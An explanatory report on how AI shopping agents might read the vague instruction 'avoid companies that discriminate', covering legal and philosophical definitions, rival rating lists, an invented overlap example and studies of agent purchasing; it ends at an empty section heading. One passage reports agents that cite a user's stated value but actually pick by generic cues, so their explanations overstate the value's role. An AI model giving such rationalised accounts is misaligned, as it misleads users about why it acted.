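# How language models interpret vague ethical instructions such as "avoid companies that discriminate"

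## What the instruction leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as web search, a browser or a payment service. Users can attach ethical conditions to a task in everyday words, such as "avoid companies that discriminate." This condition is underspecified because it leaves out details the agent needs before it can act, such as which conduct counts as discrimination and how good the evidence has to be. The user can supply these details by explaining what the words meant, or the model's developer, the company that trained the model and wrote its standing rules, can supply them in advance. If neither has done so, the model falls back on a default, the choice it makes when the user has said nothing on the point.

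### From a request to an order

Suppose an office manager asks a shopping agent to order paper, pens and toner and to avoid companies that discriminate. The agent starts with this request, a description of each tool it may call, and instructions that the developer wrote long before to set its role and limits. As it works, it also receives product listings, prices and perhaps a news story about a lawsuit against one of the sellers.

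Any of this text can help to fill a gap, though not equally well. The developer's instructions might contain a definition of discrimination. A search result can show that a former employee sued a stationery wholesaler in 2019, but not whether this office manager objects to buying from it. A chatbot could reply with three paragraphs on the wholesaler's mixed record, but an agent ordering toner must choose a seller, so it ends up either excluding or keeping every firm it considers.

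The instruction "avoid companies that discriminate" is both ambiguous and incomplete. "Discriminate" can mean treating people unequally or applying a rule that affects them unequally, and "avoid" can mean "never buy from" or "prefer other companies". The instruction also doesn't specify how many years back the agent should look, and no interpretation of its words can supply that information.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a query underspecified when its words and the available context together cannot single out the sequence of actions the user intended. Context can supply the missing information, so the office manager's sentence would be complete at a firm whose purchasing policy already names the suppliers it will not use. Context can also resolve ambiguity, but a sentence with only one meaning may still leave the agent without a date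 or a price limit.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of both defects on 48 computer tasks. The researchers started with full descriptions and made the goal, context or constraints of each task ambiguous or left them out. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its text and operates its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. An unclear goal cut the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. Those constraints were rules about which data and tools an agent may use, and the scoring counted breaches of rules the agent had never seen, so we can't assume the same figure for shopping. The pattern is still relevant to the office manager, because "avoid companies that discriminate" is a constraint, and an agent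 can order the toner without settling what it means.

### Which conduct counts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, an entry by Anthony Sangiuliano (2026), starts from a generic definition, on which something discriminates against a person if it disadvantages that person because of some trait they have. Philosophers call it direct discrimination when an employer fires a woman out of dislike for women. If the employer instead fires everyone under 5′10″ without ever thinking about sex, the rule is indirect discrimination, because women are shorter on average and so more women lose their jobs.

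Philosophers disagree about whether the height rule is discrimination, and much of the dispute is about what the word "because" means. The rule does not discriminate if "because" refers to the employer's motives, since sex played no part in them, but it does if "because" refers to causes, since being a woman helps explain why an employee falls under the rule. Benjamin Eidelson defends the narrower view, based on motives. He argues that the causal view would count a state's failure to increase funding for middle schools as discrimination, because groups that are already badly off would suffer most from it. Sophia Moreau takes the other side. She argues that an employer who unjustifiably burdens a group through inattention negligently fails to give that group's interests equal weight.

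British and American statutes cover both direct and indirect discrimination. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It lists nine such characteristics, including age, disability, race, sex and sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American lawyers call the direct kind disparate treatment and the indirect kind disparate impact. A practice with a disparate impact can be lawful if the employer shows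 that it is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".

Under both statutes, then, whether a rule discriminates depends on the employer's reasons for it. A fire department could defend a height rule that a stationery warehouse might not be able to. An agent that finds only the unequal result would still need to know the employer's reasons to apply the legal definition.

The US government's position also shifted in 2026. Take a wholesaler that rejects every applicant with a criminal record. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, warned employers that such blanket rules could disproportionately exclude Black and Hispanic applicants and so break the law. On 28 October 2026 it withdrew the warning in a 2-1 party-line vote, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) recounts. In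 June the Justice Department had gone further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. The statute has not changed, however, and private plaintiffs can still sue the wholesaler. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII, and that the department's opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision.

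Defaulting to the law therefore doesn't fully settle what counts as discrimination. The developer or the model would still have to pick a country and, in the United States, choose between the text of the statute and the priorities of the agency that enforces it. The user may not have had a legal definition in mind, and some philosophers of law hold that lay and legal ideas of discrimination differ considerably. Wouter Vandenhole's review of the international treaties that outlaw discrimination, quoted in an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also found no universally accepted definition.

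A third kind of conduct is failing to protect a group. The Equality Act requires employers and service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, such as altering a physical feature of a building or supplying information in an accessible format. It classes failure to do so as discrimination, so a firm can discriminate by doing nothing. This duty concerns disability, but a user may also want to avoid other companies that fail to protect a group, such as a seller that tolerates harassment of its gay staff.

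### Programmes for under-represented groups

The instruction also leaves open whether a mentoring scheme restricted to Black employees counts as discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of which traits matter are symmetrical, meaning that if people can be discriminated against for their race, this applies to advantaged races as well as disadvantaged ones. On these accounts, the scheme may discriminate against white employees who cannot join. The group disadvantage view is asymmetrical. It limits discrimination to traits that mark out groups that have a history of disadvantage or are among the worst off, so it does not count those employees as victims. This view conflicts with a common intuition that one can wrong a member of an advantaged group by holding a trait against that person. Symmetrical accounts have to explain why many people think of women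 or racial minorities, not "sex" or "race" in general, when they hear the word discrimination.

Federal agencies in the United States now lean firmly towards symmetry. The EEOC's technical guidance on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) treats limiting an employee group to members of one protected class as possible unlawful segregation, according to CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025). In June 2026 the agency's chair made race and sex discrimination arising from DEI efforts an enforcement priority, according to Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026). At the end of that month the EEOC finished withdrawing its 1979 guidance on voluntary affirmative action. The guidance was part of a framework that employers had relied on for nearly five decades (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The British statute is asymmetrical on one point, because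 it does not count treating disabled people more favourably as disability discrimination against people without a disability.

Two users who disagree about what counts as discrimination would give the same instruction. One wants the agent to exclude the seller that runs the mentoring scheme. The other sees the scheme as a remedy for discrimination, and might object instead to a competitor that has just closed its own. If the agent guesses wrong, it can buy from the company the user wanted to avoid.

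### Evidence, ownership, period and cost

Even a user who knows exactly what conduct they mean has not said what evidence should convince the agent that it took place. An allegation is one party's account. A settlement usually ends a dispute without any finding that the account was true, and an employer may settle because a trial would cost more. A final ruling is the strongest evidence of the three, but also the hardest to find. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counted approximately 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues nationwide in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Private plaintiffs bring cases too, but an agent that waits for a final ruling will still miss much real discrimination, while one that acts on allegations will punish some firms that did nothing wrong. Title VII also mentions consent judgments, which are court orders that the parties have agreed on and could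 count as either settlements or rulings.

Statistics are even harder to classify. In a disparate-impact case, the employee first identifies a practice that causes the unequal outcome. The employer then defends the practice as necessary for the job, and the employee can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. When a newspaper reports only that a wholesaler hires few women, none of these steps has been taken. Yet the same figure may matter to a user who cares only about deliberate discrimination, because a large disparity that an employer cannot explain can serve as circumstantial evidence of intent, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026).

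The instruction also leaves open whose record to search. A box of pens on an online marketplace may involve the marketplace, the seller, the manufacturer and a parent company that owns one of them. Title VII has a rule for one such link. When an employer controls a company incorporated abroad, the law presumes that the employer itself engaged in that company's unlawful practices. Control depends on how far the two share operations, management, ownership or finance, and control of labour relations. This rule attributes a subsidiary's conduct to its parent, but a shopper may be concerned about buying from a blameless subsidiary because the money can reach a parent with a bad record. A test of control doesn't help with independent suppliers, so the user has to say whether they matter.

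An agent must also decide how much old misconduct should count against a firm, much as the EEOC's 2012 guidance told employers to weigh how long ago an applicant had committed an offence. A company that lost a case in 1998 may have replaced its whole management since. A user who sees exclusion as a way to change behaviour would probably disregard the old case, but a user who wants nothing to do with the firm might not. Standards also change, so the agent must choose whether to judge the wholesaler's criminal-record rule by the guidance in force when the wholesaler applied it or on the day of the order.

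The last gap is in the word "avoid", which doesn't specify how much extra expense or delay the user would accept. If the only seller with a clean record charges 3% more for toner, most users would expect the agent to buy from that seller. It is less obvious what they would want if the seller charged 60% more, or took three weeks to deliver when the printer was already empty. Unlike the other gaps, this one concerns how the agent should treat a firm that discriminates, not whether the firm does.

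### Counting the readings

A reading fills all the gaps in the instruction, so that every firm is either excluded or kept. The options below are deliberately simple and leave out cost for now.

| Gap | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | unequal treatment; unequal outcomes; failure to protect a group | 3 |
| Programmes for under-represented groups | count as discrimination; do not count | 2 |
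| Evidence | allegation; settlement; final ruling | 3 |
| Whose conduct | the firm alone; the firm with its owners and suppliers | 2 |
| Period | the last five years; any time | 2 |

Combining the options in the table gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 readings of one short instruction. Dividing the options more finely would give more. For example, a user might object to both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. Allowing any combination of one or more of the three kinds of conduct gives seven options in the first row and 168 readings. Adding a choice between paying any amount and paying up to a limit doubles that to 336. The table also doesn't specify which traits matter, and a user may care about age or political belief as much as race.

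Different readings can produce the same list of excluded firms. If the agent is comparing four sellers and either keeps or excludes each one, only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 lists are possible, so at least five of the 72 readings must produce the same list. How much the lists differ for real companies depends on the companies' records.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much information a task is missing. It describes a task as a set of variables, some known and some unknown. The combinations of values that remain possible form the feasible space, and the task is underspecified if that space contains more than one answer. The degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest number of unknown variables whose values would settle the answer in every case. For the simple set above, k is at most five, because answers to five questions,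 taken in the order of the table, would cut the 72 readings to 24, then 12, 4, 2 and 1.

A particular user may need to answer fewer questions. In their example, someone who knows only that an animal can swim needs three more facts to tell a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle apart in every case, but if the animal is a shark, learning that it has gills is enough. Similarly, suppose the office manager cares only about final rulings, and none of the four sellers, their owners or their suppliers has ever lost a discrimination case. The agent then needs no other answer from the manager and can buy from any of the four.

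## How the list of excluded firms changes with the definition

An agent that searches the web for American companies that discriminate will find several lists. It could exclude companies that have lost a discrimination case in court or settled one with a regulator. It could exclude those that score badly on the Corporate Equality Index, a yearly rating of large employers by the LGBTQ+ rights group Human Rights Campaign. It could exclude those that the 1792 Exchange, a conservative non-profit, rates as likely to turn people away for their beliefs. Or it could exclude companies that a regulator has accused of using diversity programmes to discriminate against men or white people.

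Each of these readings of the instruction would strike some users as the obvious one. They differ most in whom they treat as the victims. Court records can concern any protected group, but the Equality Index is about LGBTQ+ staff, the 1792 Exchange focuses mainly on conservative and religious customers and employees, and the diversity cases are about men and white workers. Fortune (2026) described the recent cases against Nike and a Coca-Cola bottler as a fight over who gets to claim discrimination. That question is partisan in the United States, so a user's politics will often predict which list they would accept.

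### The Corporate Equality Index

The index scores employers out of 100 on four criteria: a written policy against discrimination that names sexual orientation and gender identity, employee benefits, workplace culture (such as training and employee groups), and outreach to LGBTQ+ people outside the company. According to the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's *State of the Workplace for LGBTQ+ Americans and Corporate Equality Index 2026* (2026), 1,426 of the 1,450 companies it rated have the written policy, so the policy criterion hardly separates them.

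The companies differ more on benefits. Only 1,115 met the standard for spouses and partners, which expects companies to cover unmarried partners as well as treat all married couples alike. The foundation includes unmarried partners because it thinks marriage leaves LGBTQ+ people exposed to other kinds of discrimination. A company that insures all employees' spouses but no unmarried partners would not meet the standard, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

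A low score is therefore mostly evidence about a company's policies. The foundation warns that "policy does not equal practice", and an employer with a perfect score could still lose a case brought by a gay employee whose manager harassed him. The score would also reveal little about whether an employer refuses to hire Black applicants.

An agent using the index would have to decide what counts as a low rating. The average among Fortune 500 companies is 88, so a cut-off of 50 and a cut-off of 90 would give very different lists. It would also have to decide how to treat companies that no longer take part. The number of Fortune 500 companies that filled in the foundation's survey fell from 377 in 2025 to 131 in 2026. The foundation calls a rating "verified" if the company submitted a survey that year, and 108 of the 131 earned a verified 100. An agent that trusted only verified ratings could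 therefore exclude at most 23 of the Fortune 500, even if it treated 99 as a low score. Another 245 have ratings based on earlier surveys, and the remaining 124 have no survey-based rating. If the agent treated not taking part as a bad sign, its list would grow to several hundred companies.

The foundation argues that the drop in submissions does not mean companies are abandoning their policies, because the companies that took part kept or extended theirs. But this evidence covers only the companies that stayed, and companies that were cutting back had more reason to leave. In the foundation's survey, 39.1% of US workers said their employer had reduced, rebranded or dropped at least one diversity practice in the past year.

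The criteria have also changed. From 2006 to 2011, an employer could get a perfect score if its health plan dropped at least one of five common exclusions for transgender employees. The 2012 edition required full cover for medically necessary treatment, so an employer that had changed nothing could lose its perfect score. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of perfect scores still rose from 13 in 2002 to 545 in 2023. Conservative critics take this as a sign of pressure. The Colson Center, a Christian organisation, calls the Human Rights Campaign an enforcer of ideology and argues that companies comply because they fear being called homophobic.

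### The 1792 Exchange

Nathan Estruth, a former Procter & Gamble executive, founded the 1792 Exchange in 2021. Its stated aim is to steer public companies "back to neutral on ideological issues" (Ballotpedia, *1792 Exchange*). In January 2023 it released its first ratings, covering more than 1,000 companies, and presented them as a guide for people worried about losing a bank account or a service over their religious or political beliefs (The Washington Times, 2023). By September 2025 it rated more than 3,500 companies as Lower, Medium or High Risk.

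Media Bias Fact Check's *1792 Exchange* lists the six criteria behind the ratings: denying service over beliefs, employment policies, discriminatory charitable giving, support for ideological causes, spending company money on those causes, and political contributions. A company can do any of the last three without treating one customer or employee worse than another.

The definition of discrimination affects which companies are excluded. In an opinion piece for Fox News in early 2023, Justin Haskins urged conservatives to stop doing business with "High Risk" companies and named 51 of them, including five in transport. He conceded that the transport companies do not regularly refuse business on ideological or religious grounds. American Airlines had opposed a Florida law restricting what young children are taught about sex and gender identity, and Southwest had opposed state voting laws. Someone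 who defines discrimination as treating a person worse would not call either of these discrimination. Haskins's complaint about Bank of America comes closer to that definition, since he wrote that the bank vets its vendors on their commitment to LGBTQ views.

Media Bias Fact Check, a website that grades publishers for slant and accuracy, rates the 1792 Exchange as right-biased and its factual reporting as mixed. It criticises the organisation for choosing sources that suit its outlook and for penalising companies simply for having progressive policies. Its example is the software company Atlassian, which the 1792 Exchange rated Medium Risk and criticised for complying with the Human Rights Campaign's policies. The website's grades are also judgments, but even a reader who rejects them can see from the Atlassian case that the same conduct can raise a company's standing in one rating and lower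 it in the other.

The two organisations share one method, looking for a written policy that protects the people they care about. An early 1792 Exchange entry on Coca-Cola, quoted on the blog Behind the Black, faulted the company for having no policy against viewpoint discrimination. Federal employment law protects religion but not political opinion, so a company could comply fully with Title VII and still lack such a policy.

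The two audiences also interpret a company's withdrawal from the Equality Index in opposite ways. Walmart announced in November 2024 that it would stop taking part, Fortune (2024) reported. McDonald's did the same in January 2025, after Ford and Harley-Davidson, according to Newsday. The 1792 Exchange tracks companies that leave the index or end their diversity programmes, and treats those steps as a return to business. A user who relies on the Equality Index might see Walmart's announcement as a reason to start avoiding the company.

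### Cases against diversity programmes

The newest list comes from the EEOC, which in February 2026 sued Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast, a bottler and distributor, over a two-day networking event to which the company had invited only women. About 250 attended on full pay, with hotel rooms provided, according to the complaint described in Mondaq's *EEOC Sues Coca-Cola Distributor For Sex Discrimination*. A male production worker had complained, and the agency had found "reasonable cause" to believe that the company broke the law. That finding is stronger evidence than one employee's complaint, but the agency that made it is also the plaintiff.

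In May 2026, the EEOC sued the New York Times over its decision not to promote a white man to deputy real estate editor. The newspaper had set a goal in 2021 of raising the number of Black and Latino employees in leadership by 50%, and it assessed managers partly on diversity. The agency argues that these goals explain why the man did not reach the final interviews and why the job went to an outside candidate with little or no experience covering real estate. The National Law Review's *Flipping the Script* (2026) warns employers that written diversity goals can serve as evidence in such cases. The goals are public, but the agency still has to prove that they were the reason he was not promoted.

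Two other disputes have not reached that stage. Michigan Public's *Nike faces federal probe over allegations of discrimination against white workers* (2026) reports that the EEOC asked a court in February 2026 to make Nike hand over information, including how it chose employees for layoffs, for an investigation into alleged bias against white workers. The EEOC had also accused the insurer Northwestern Mutual of failing to comply with a subpoena over alleged bias against white men. Insurance Journal's *Nike Facing Probe Over Alleged Discrimination Against White Workers* (2026) reports that Northwestern denies wrongdoing and calls the subpoena too broad because it arose from one worker's complaint.

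*Nike Sued to Comply With EEOC Probe Over White Worker Bias* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the EEOC's investigation of Nike began with a charge that Andrea Lucas, now the agency's chair, opened herself in May 2024. Most EEOC investigations begin with a worker's complaint. Critics think the agency's priorities now distort the whole record. *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims* (Covert, 2026) reports that investigators are closing other claims quickly so that they can look for the cases Lucas wants. Lucas answers that "reverse discrimination" is not a separate category and that all race and sex discrimination is equally unlawful. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court similarly rejected the tougher standard of proof that some courts had applied to plaintiffs from majority groups.

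If Lucas is right about the law and Covert is also right about the agency's workload, a company's absence from the EEOC's docket may depend more on where investigators looked than on how the company treats its staff. The list of rulings and settlements would also be less reliable, because a claim the agency drops is less likely to end in either.

### Ten real companies

The table below gives at least one record for each of ten large companies. The 2023 High Risk ratings come from Haskins's article. Boeing's rating comes from a 1792 Exchange report on 36 federal contractors, which The Daily Wire's *Defense Contractors, Others At High Risk Of Violating Trump’s Anti-DEI Order* covered in 2025.

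| Company | Record | Date | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | 1792 High Risk | Early 2023 | Private rating |
| Bank of America | 1792 High Risk | Early 2023 | Private rating |
| Boeing | 1792 High Risk | 2025 | Private rating |
| The Coca-Cola Company | 1792 High Risk | Early 2023 | Private rating |
| Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast | EEOC lawsuit over a women-only event | February 2026 | Allegation |
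| McDonald's | 1792 High Risk; later left the Equality Index | Early 2023; January 2025 | Private rating; company's decision |
| New York Times | EEOC lawsuit over a promotion | May 2026 | Allegation |
| Nike | EEOC action to enforce a subpoena | February 2026 | Allegation |
| Northwestern Mutual | EEOC subpoena dispute | November 2025 | Allegation, denied |
| Walmart | 1792 High Risk; later left the Equality Index | Early 2023; November 2024 | Private rating; company's decision |

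The table shows grounds for excluding these companies, but it does not show that any of them would pass under the other readings, because they may have other records. No row contains a court's finding that the company discriminated, so an agent that required one could not exclude any of the ten on these records alone.

Some entries may also be out of date. Walmart and McDonald's got their High Risk ratings before they left the Equality Index, a step the 1792 Exchange approves of. Raytheon, another of the 36 contractors, had already announced that it was changing its practices to comply with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. An agent that copies an old list would exclude these companies for policies they may have dropped.

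Coca-Cola appears twice because the company and the bottler are separate firms. If the agent counts only a firm's own conduct, the 1792 rating excludes one and the lawsuit excludes the other. If it also counts the conduct of business partners, either record could exclude both, so the agent could rule out Coke for two users who agree on little else.

### Measuring the overlap

Comparing whole lists requires all four records for every company, checked on the same day. The next example uses ten invented companies, named by their trade, so that no record is missing. "Out" means that the reading excludes the company. In line with the criteria described above, no company has both a low Equality Index score and a High Risk rating, and several High Risk companies also face a case over their diversity programmes.

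| Invented company | Ruling or settlement | Low Equality Index score | 1792 High Risk | Diversity case | Same under all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Keep | Keep | Out | Out | No |
| Bank | Out | Keep | Out | Keep | No |
| Brewer | Keep | Out | Keep | Keep | No |
| Carmaker | Out | Out | Keep | Keep | No |
| Clothing chain | Keep | Keep | Out | Out | No |
| Grocer | Out | Out | Keep | Keep | No |
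| Hotel chain | Out | Keep | Out | Out | No |
| Insurer | Keep | Keep | Keep | Out | No |
| Paper maker | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Software company | Keep | Keep | Out | Keep | No |

The overlap of two lists is the number of firms on both, divided by the number on at least one of them. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no firm in common. For lists A and B,

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

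The rulings list contains the bank, the carmaker, the grocer and the hotel chain. The Equality Index list contains the brewer, the carmaker and the grocer. Two firms are on both lists and five are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.40.

| Pair of lists | On both | On at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings and Equality Index | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Rulings and 1792 Exchange | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
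| Rulings and diversity cases | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Equality Index and 1792 Exchange | 0 | 8 | 0.00 |
| Equality Index and diversity cases | 0 | 7 | 0.00 |
| 1792 Exchange and diversity cases | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

A simpler measure would be the share of all firms that two readings treat alike, but it overstates agreement when most firms are on neither list. Suppose two readings each exclude 20 firms out of 1,000, with none in common. They treat 960 firms alike, or 96%, but differ on every firm that either excludes. The overlap is 0, which better describes what the two users would experience.

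Overlap can also mislead, because lists of very different lengths score low even when one contains the other. The 1792 Exchange rated 147 companies High Risk in early 2023. The EEOC's list is bound to be shorter, since Littler counted at least a dozen subpoena enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year in addition to the roughly 97 lawsuits, and those cover every kind of discrimination. If the agency had pursued ten companies over diversity programmes and all ten were among the 147, the overlap would be 10/147, or about 0.07. Reporting the number of shared firms alongside the ratio is therefore useful for real lists.

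### Which firms the words settle

In the invented example, only one of the ten firms, the paper maker, has the same status under all four readings of the user's instruction. Whether the other nine are excluded depends on which reading is chosen, and if the user doesn't choose one, the model or its developer does.

The figure of one in ten comes from invented records and is not an estimate for real companies, but some of the reasoning behind it still applies. The instruction's wording alone excludes a firm only if the firm is on every list, so if any two lists have no firms in common, it excludes none. This is probably true of the lists based on the Equality Index and the 1792 Exchange, because the two reward such different conduct. An agent might then be able to say that some firms are acceptable on all of these readings, but not that any firm is unacceptable on all of them. Adding a fifth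 reading cannot increase the number of firms on which all the readings agree.

The choice of definition will probably affect large companies more often than small ones, because large companies employ more people who might sue and attract more attention from raters. The Equality Index covers 1,450 companies and the 1792 Exchange about 3,500, so a family-run stationery wholesaler will usually appear in neither. The agent would keep the wholesaler under every definition because nobody has checked it. A user who wanted the instruction to reward good employers may not want that.

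An agent could combine the lists instead of choosing one. If it excluded every firm on any list, only the paper maker would remain, and a user who needed a flight would have no airline to book. If it excluded only firms on all four lists, it would exclude nobody. It could also exclude firms on at least two lists, which would rule out the airline, the bank, the carmaker, the clothing chain, the grocer and the hotel chain. But that result depends on how many lists each political side contributes, which is up to whoever assembles them. The airline and the clothing chain are excluded only because they appear in both the 1792 Exchange's list and the diversity cases, which reflect similar political concerns. Without the diversity cases, only the other four firms would be excluded.

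Two office managers might give the agent the same instruction, one with the Equality Index in mind and the other with the 1792 Exchange. The first wants to avoid the brewer, the carmaker and the grocer, while the second wants to avoid the airline, the bank, the clothing chain, the hotel chain and the software company. If the agent applies the Equality Index to both requests, it excludes exactly the firms the first manager wants to avoid. For the second manager, it excludes three firms the manager doesn't object to and allows all five that the manager wants to avoid.

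## How shopping agents act on a stated value

To follow an ethical instruction, a shopping agent has to connect the user's words to something it can see or look up. An agent ordering toner sees a shop page with prices, star ratings, delivery dates and perhaps a label for woman-owned businesses. It would have to search elsewhere for a list of companies that discriminate. Researchers have studied how agents apply values such as frugality and tradition, but none of their experiments tested "avoid companies that discriminate". The experiments can therefore show how agents handle value words in general, but not which companies this instruction would exclude.

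### From a value word to a purchase

An agent usually begins by choosing a visible feature to treat as a sign of the value. It then searches or filters for that feature and stops at an option it can justify. If a user values tradition, the agent might treat "family-owned" as a sign of it, search for coffee shops and pick the first one whose description mentions a founding family.

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) recorded agents at each of these steps. They built replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Yelp, and set 14 tasks that ranged from buying milk to choosing a condo in San Francisco. The prompt named a user, Sarah, and one thing she valued, with a definition. Six of the 12 options were abstract values, such as universalism, tradition and frugality, and six were more concrete preferences, such as vegan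 products, luxury and cost savings. In a baseline condition, the agents received only the task.

The four agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, which newer models have since surpassed. They reached the final page in 427 runs, about 76% of the total. Of those runs, 220 had a stated value, 152 had a preference and 55 had neither.

The agents' written reasoning fell into three kinds. In interpretive reasoning, the agent explained which features of the page would express the value. In procedural reasoning, it listed the filters or searches it would use. In rationalisation, it mentioned the value but then followed a generic cue, such as a discount. Agents given abstract values mostly used interpretive reasoning and compared more items before choosing. Agents given preferences used more procedural reasoning and made shorter searches, because an agent can often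 turn a word like "vegan" into a filter.

Even with the preferences, the agents sometimes had to guess. One took the word "vegetarian" in a café review as a sign that the café might suit vegans. Another, asked to support local businesses, thought a milk brand called Hoosier Hill Farm might be local. "Avoid companies that discriminate" is closer to the abstract values. It would be closer to a preference if it were reworded as "Exclude companies that have lost a Title VII case", although online shops don't usually have a filter for that.

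Universalism is the value in the experiment closest to a concern about discrimination. The prompt's definition covered tolerance and the welfare of all people, as well as nature. Agents looked for organic products, eco-friendly labels and signs of ethical labour, and sometimes treated a brand's durability as a sign of universalism. An agent could therefore have chosen organic milk for a user who cared mainly about tolerance. The researchers also needed stand-ins to score the results, such as counting a shorter, lower-emission flight route as a universalist choice. A good score shows that the agent found the feature the researchers had in mind, which may not be the one the user cared about.

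An agent ordering toner might similarly use the label for woman-owned businesses. The label identifies a company's owner but reveals little about how the company treats its staff. Using it could also cause different errors for the two office managers, since the one who relies on the 1792 Exchange might see a preference for such businesses as discrimination.

Agents did not always act on the stand-in they had chosen for a value. In one pattern, an agent asked to respect tradition wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés. It then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. The prompt had told agents to report how they were thinking about Sarah's value, which may have encouraged them to mention it even when it did not affect their choice. A user who read only the explanation would overestimate how much the value had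 influenced the purchase.

Runs that the researchers judged aligned with the stated value took 1.77 more steps on average than misaligned runs. The relationship is weak, though. The paper reports that alignment is associated with 13% of the variation in step counts, but its test statistic (F = 6.53, with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom) implies about 3%. The result also doesn't show that making an agent search longer would improve its choice.

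When the prompt gave no value, the agents tended towards frugality and conformity, justifying purchases by low prices, high ratings and bestseller badges. On average, they chose milk at the 28th percentile of available prices, headphones at the 9th and shoes at the 42nd. These figures rest on only a few purchases of each product, because the 55 valid baseline runs were spread over 14 tasks. But if an agent found nothing on the page that it could connect with discrimination, the same defaults might well decide what it bought.

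Badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular items shortened the search even when the prompt named a value. GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps without badges and 2.6 with them, Claude 6.36 and 3.40, and DeepSeek 5.36 and 3.14. Operator's drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may account for part of the gap, although the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task. Badges also affected what the agents bought. When asked to buy headphones for a frugal user, they consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

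### How well agents follow explicit attributes

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a badge from the effect of the product that carries it. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal, V:

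V = position + tags + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + product effect.

The probability that an agent buys product i depends on its appeal relative to everything else on the page:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "overall pick" tag from the platform added 1.06 to V, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9. An agent that would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time would buy it 24.3% of the time with the tag. From the same 10% baseline, the tag raised the purchase rate to 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "sponsored" tag lowered the rate to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

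The models responded sensibly to explicit attributes, preferring cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews. Newer models did better on simple tasks with one clearly best choice. The models differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. If a product had a 10% chance of being bought, an extra 0.1 stars raised that chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. Position on the page also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row.

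Instructions changed some of these weights. When instructed to ignore position and prioritise price, the models became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the platform's endorsement, but they still favoured some positions. An instruction to ignore position had little effect by itself. An ethical condition would add another term to V, and its size relative to the price and rating terms would determine how often it changed the purchase.

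Those figures come from models released in 2025. Besbes and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which newer versions have also superseded. Platform endorsements still helped a product's chances, sponsored tags still hurt them, and the effect of position still varied from model to model. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), a study of 7,000 sessions with five models, found that position affected the final choice mainly when models ran at lower reasoning effort. This suggests that a user could get a different seller from the same model by changing its reasoning effort.

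Product pages rarely include information about discrimination, so an agent also has to decide whether to look for it. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested a simpler version of this problem, in which eight models had to request each detail about a coffee product separately (Market Business News, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*). With a vaguely worded goal, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29% when each request carried a simulated cost of $10. With a goal that specified the lowest price per weight, they chose it in 94% of sessions when requests were free and 83% when they cost $10.

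Models given the vague goal often did not request the package's weight when they faced the $10 charge, and they could not work out the unit price without it. The charge was artificial, but searching court records and tracing a seller's owners do take time and computing power. An agent told only to avoid companies that discriminate might skip this work and rely on the listing. Asking it to check for court rulings would give it a more definite reason to look.

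### The same shelf, different purchases

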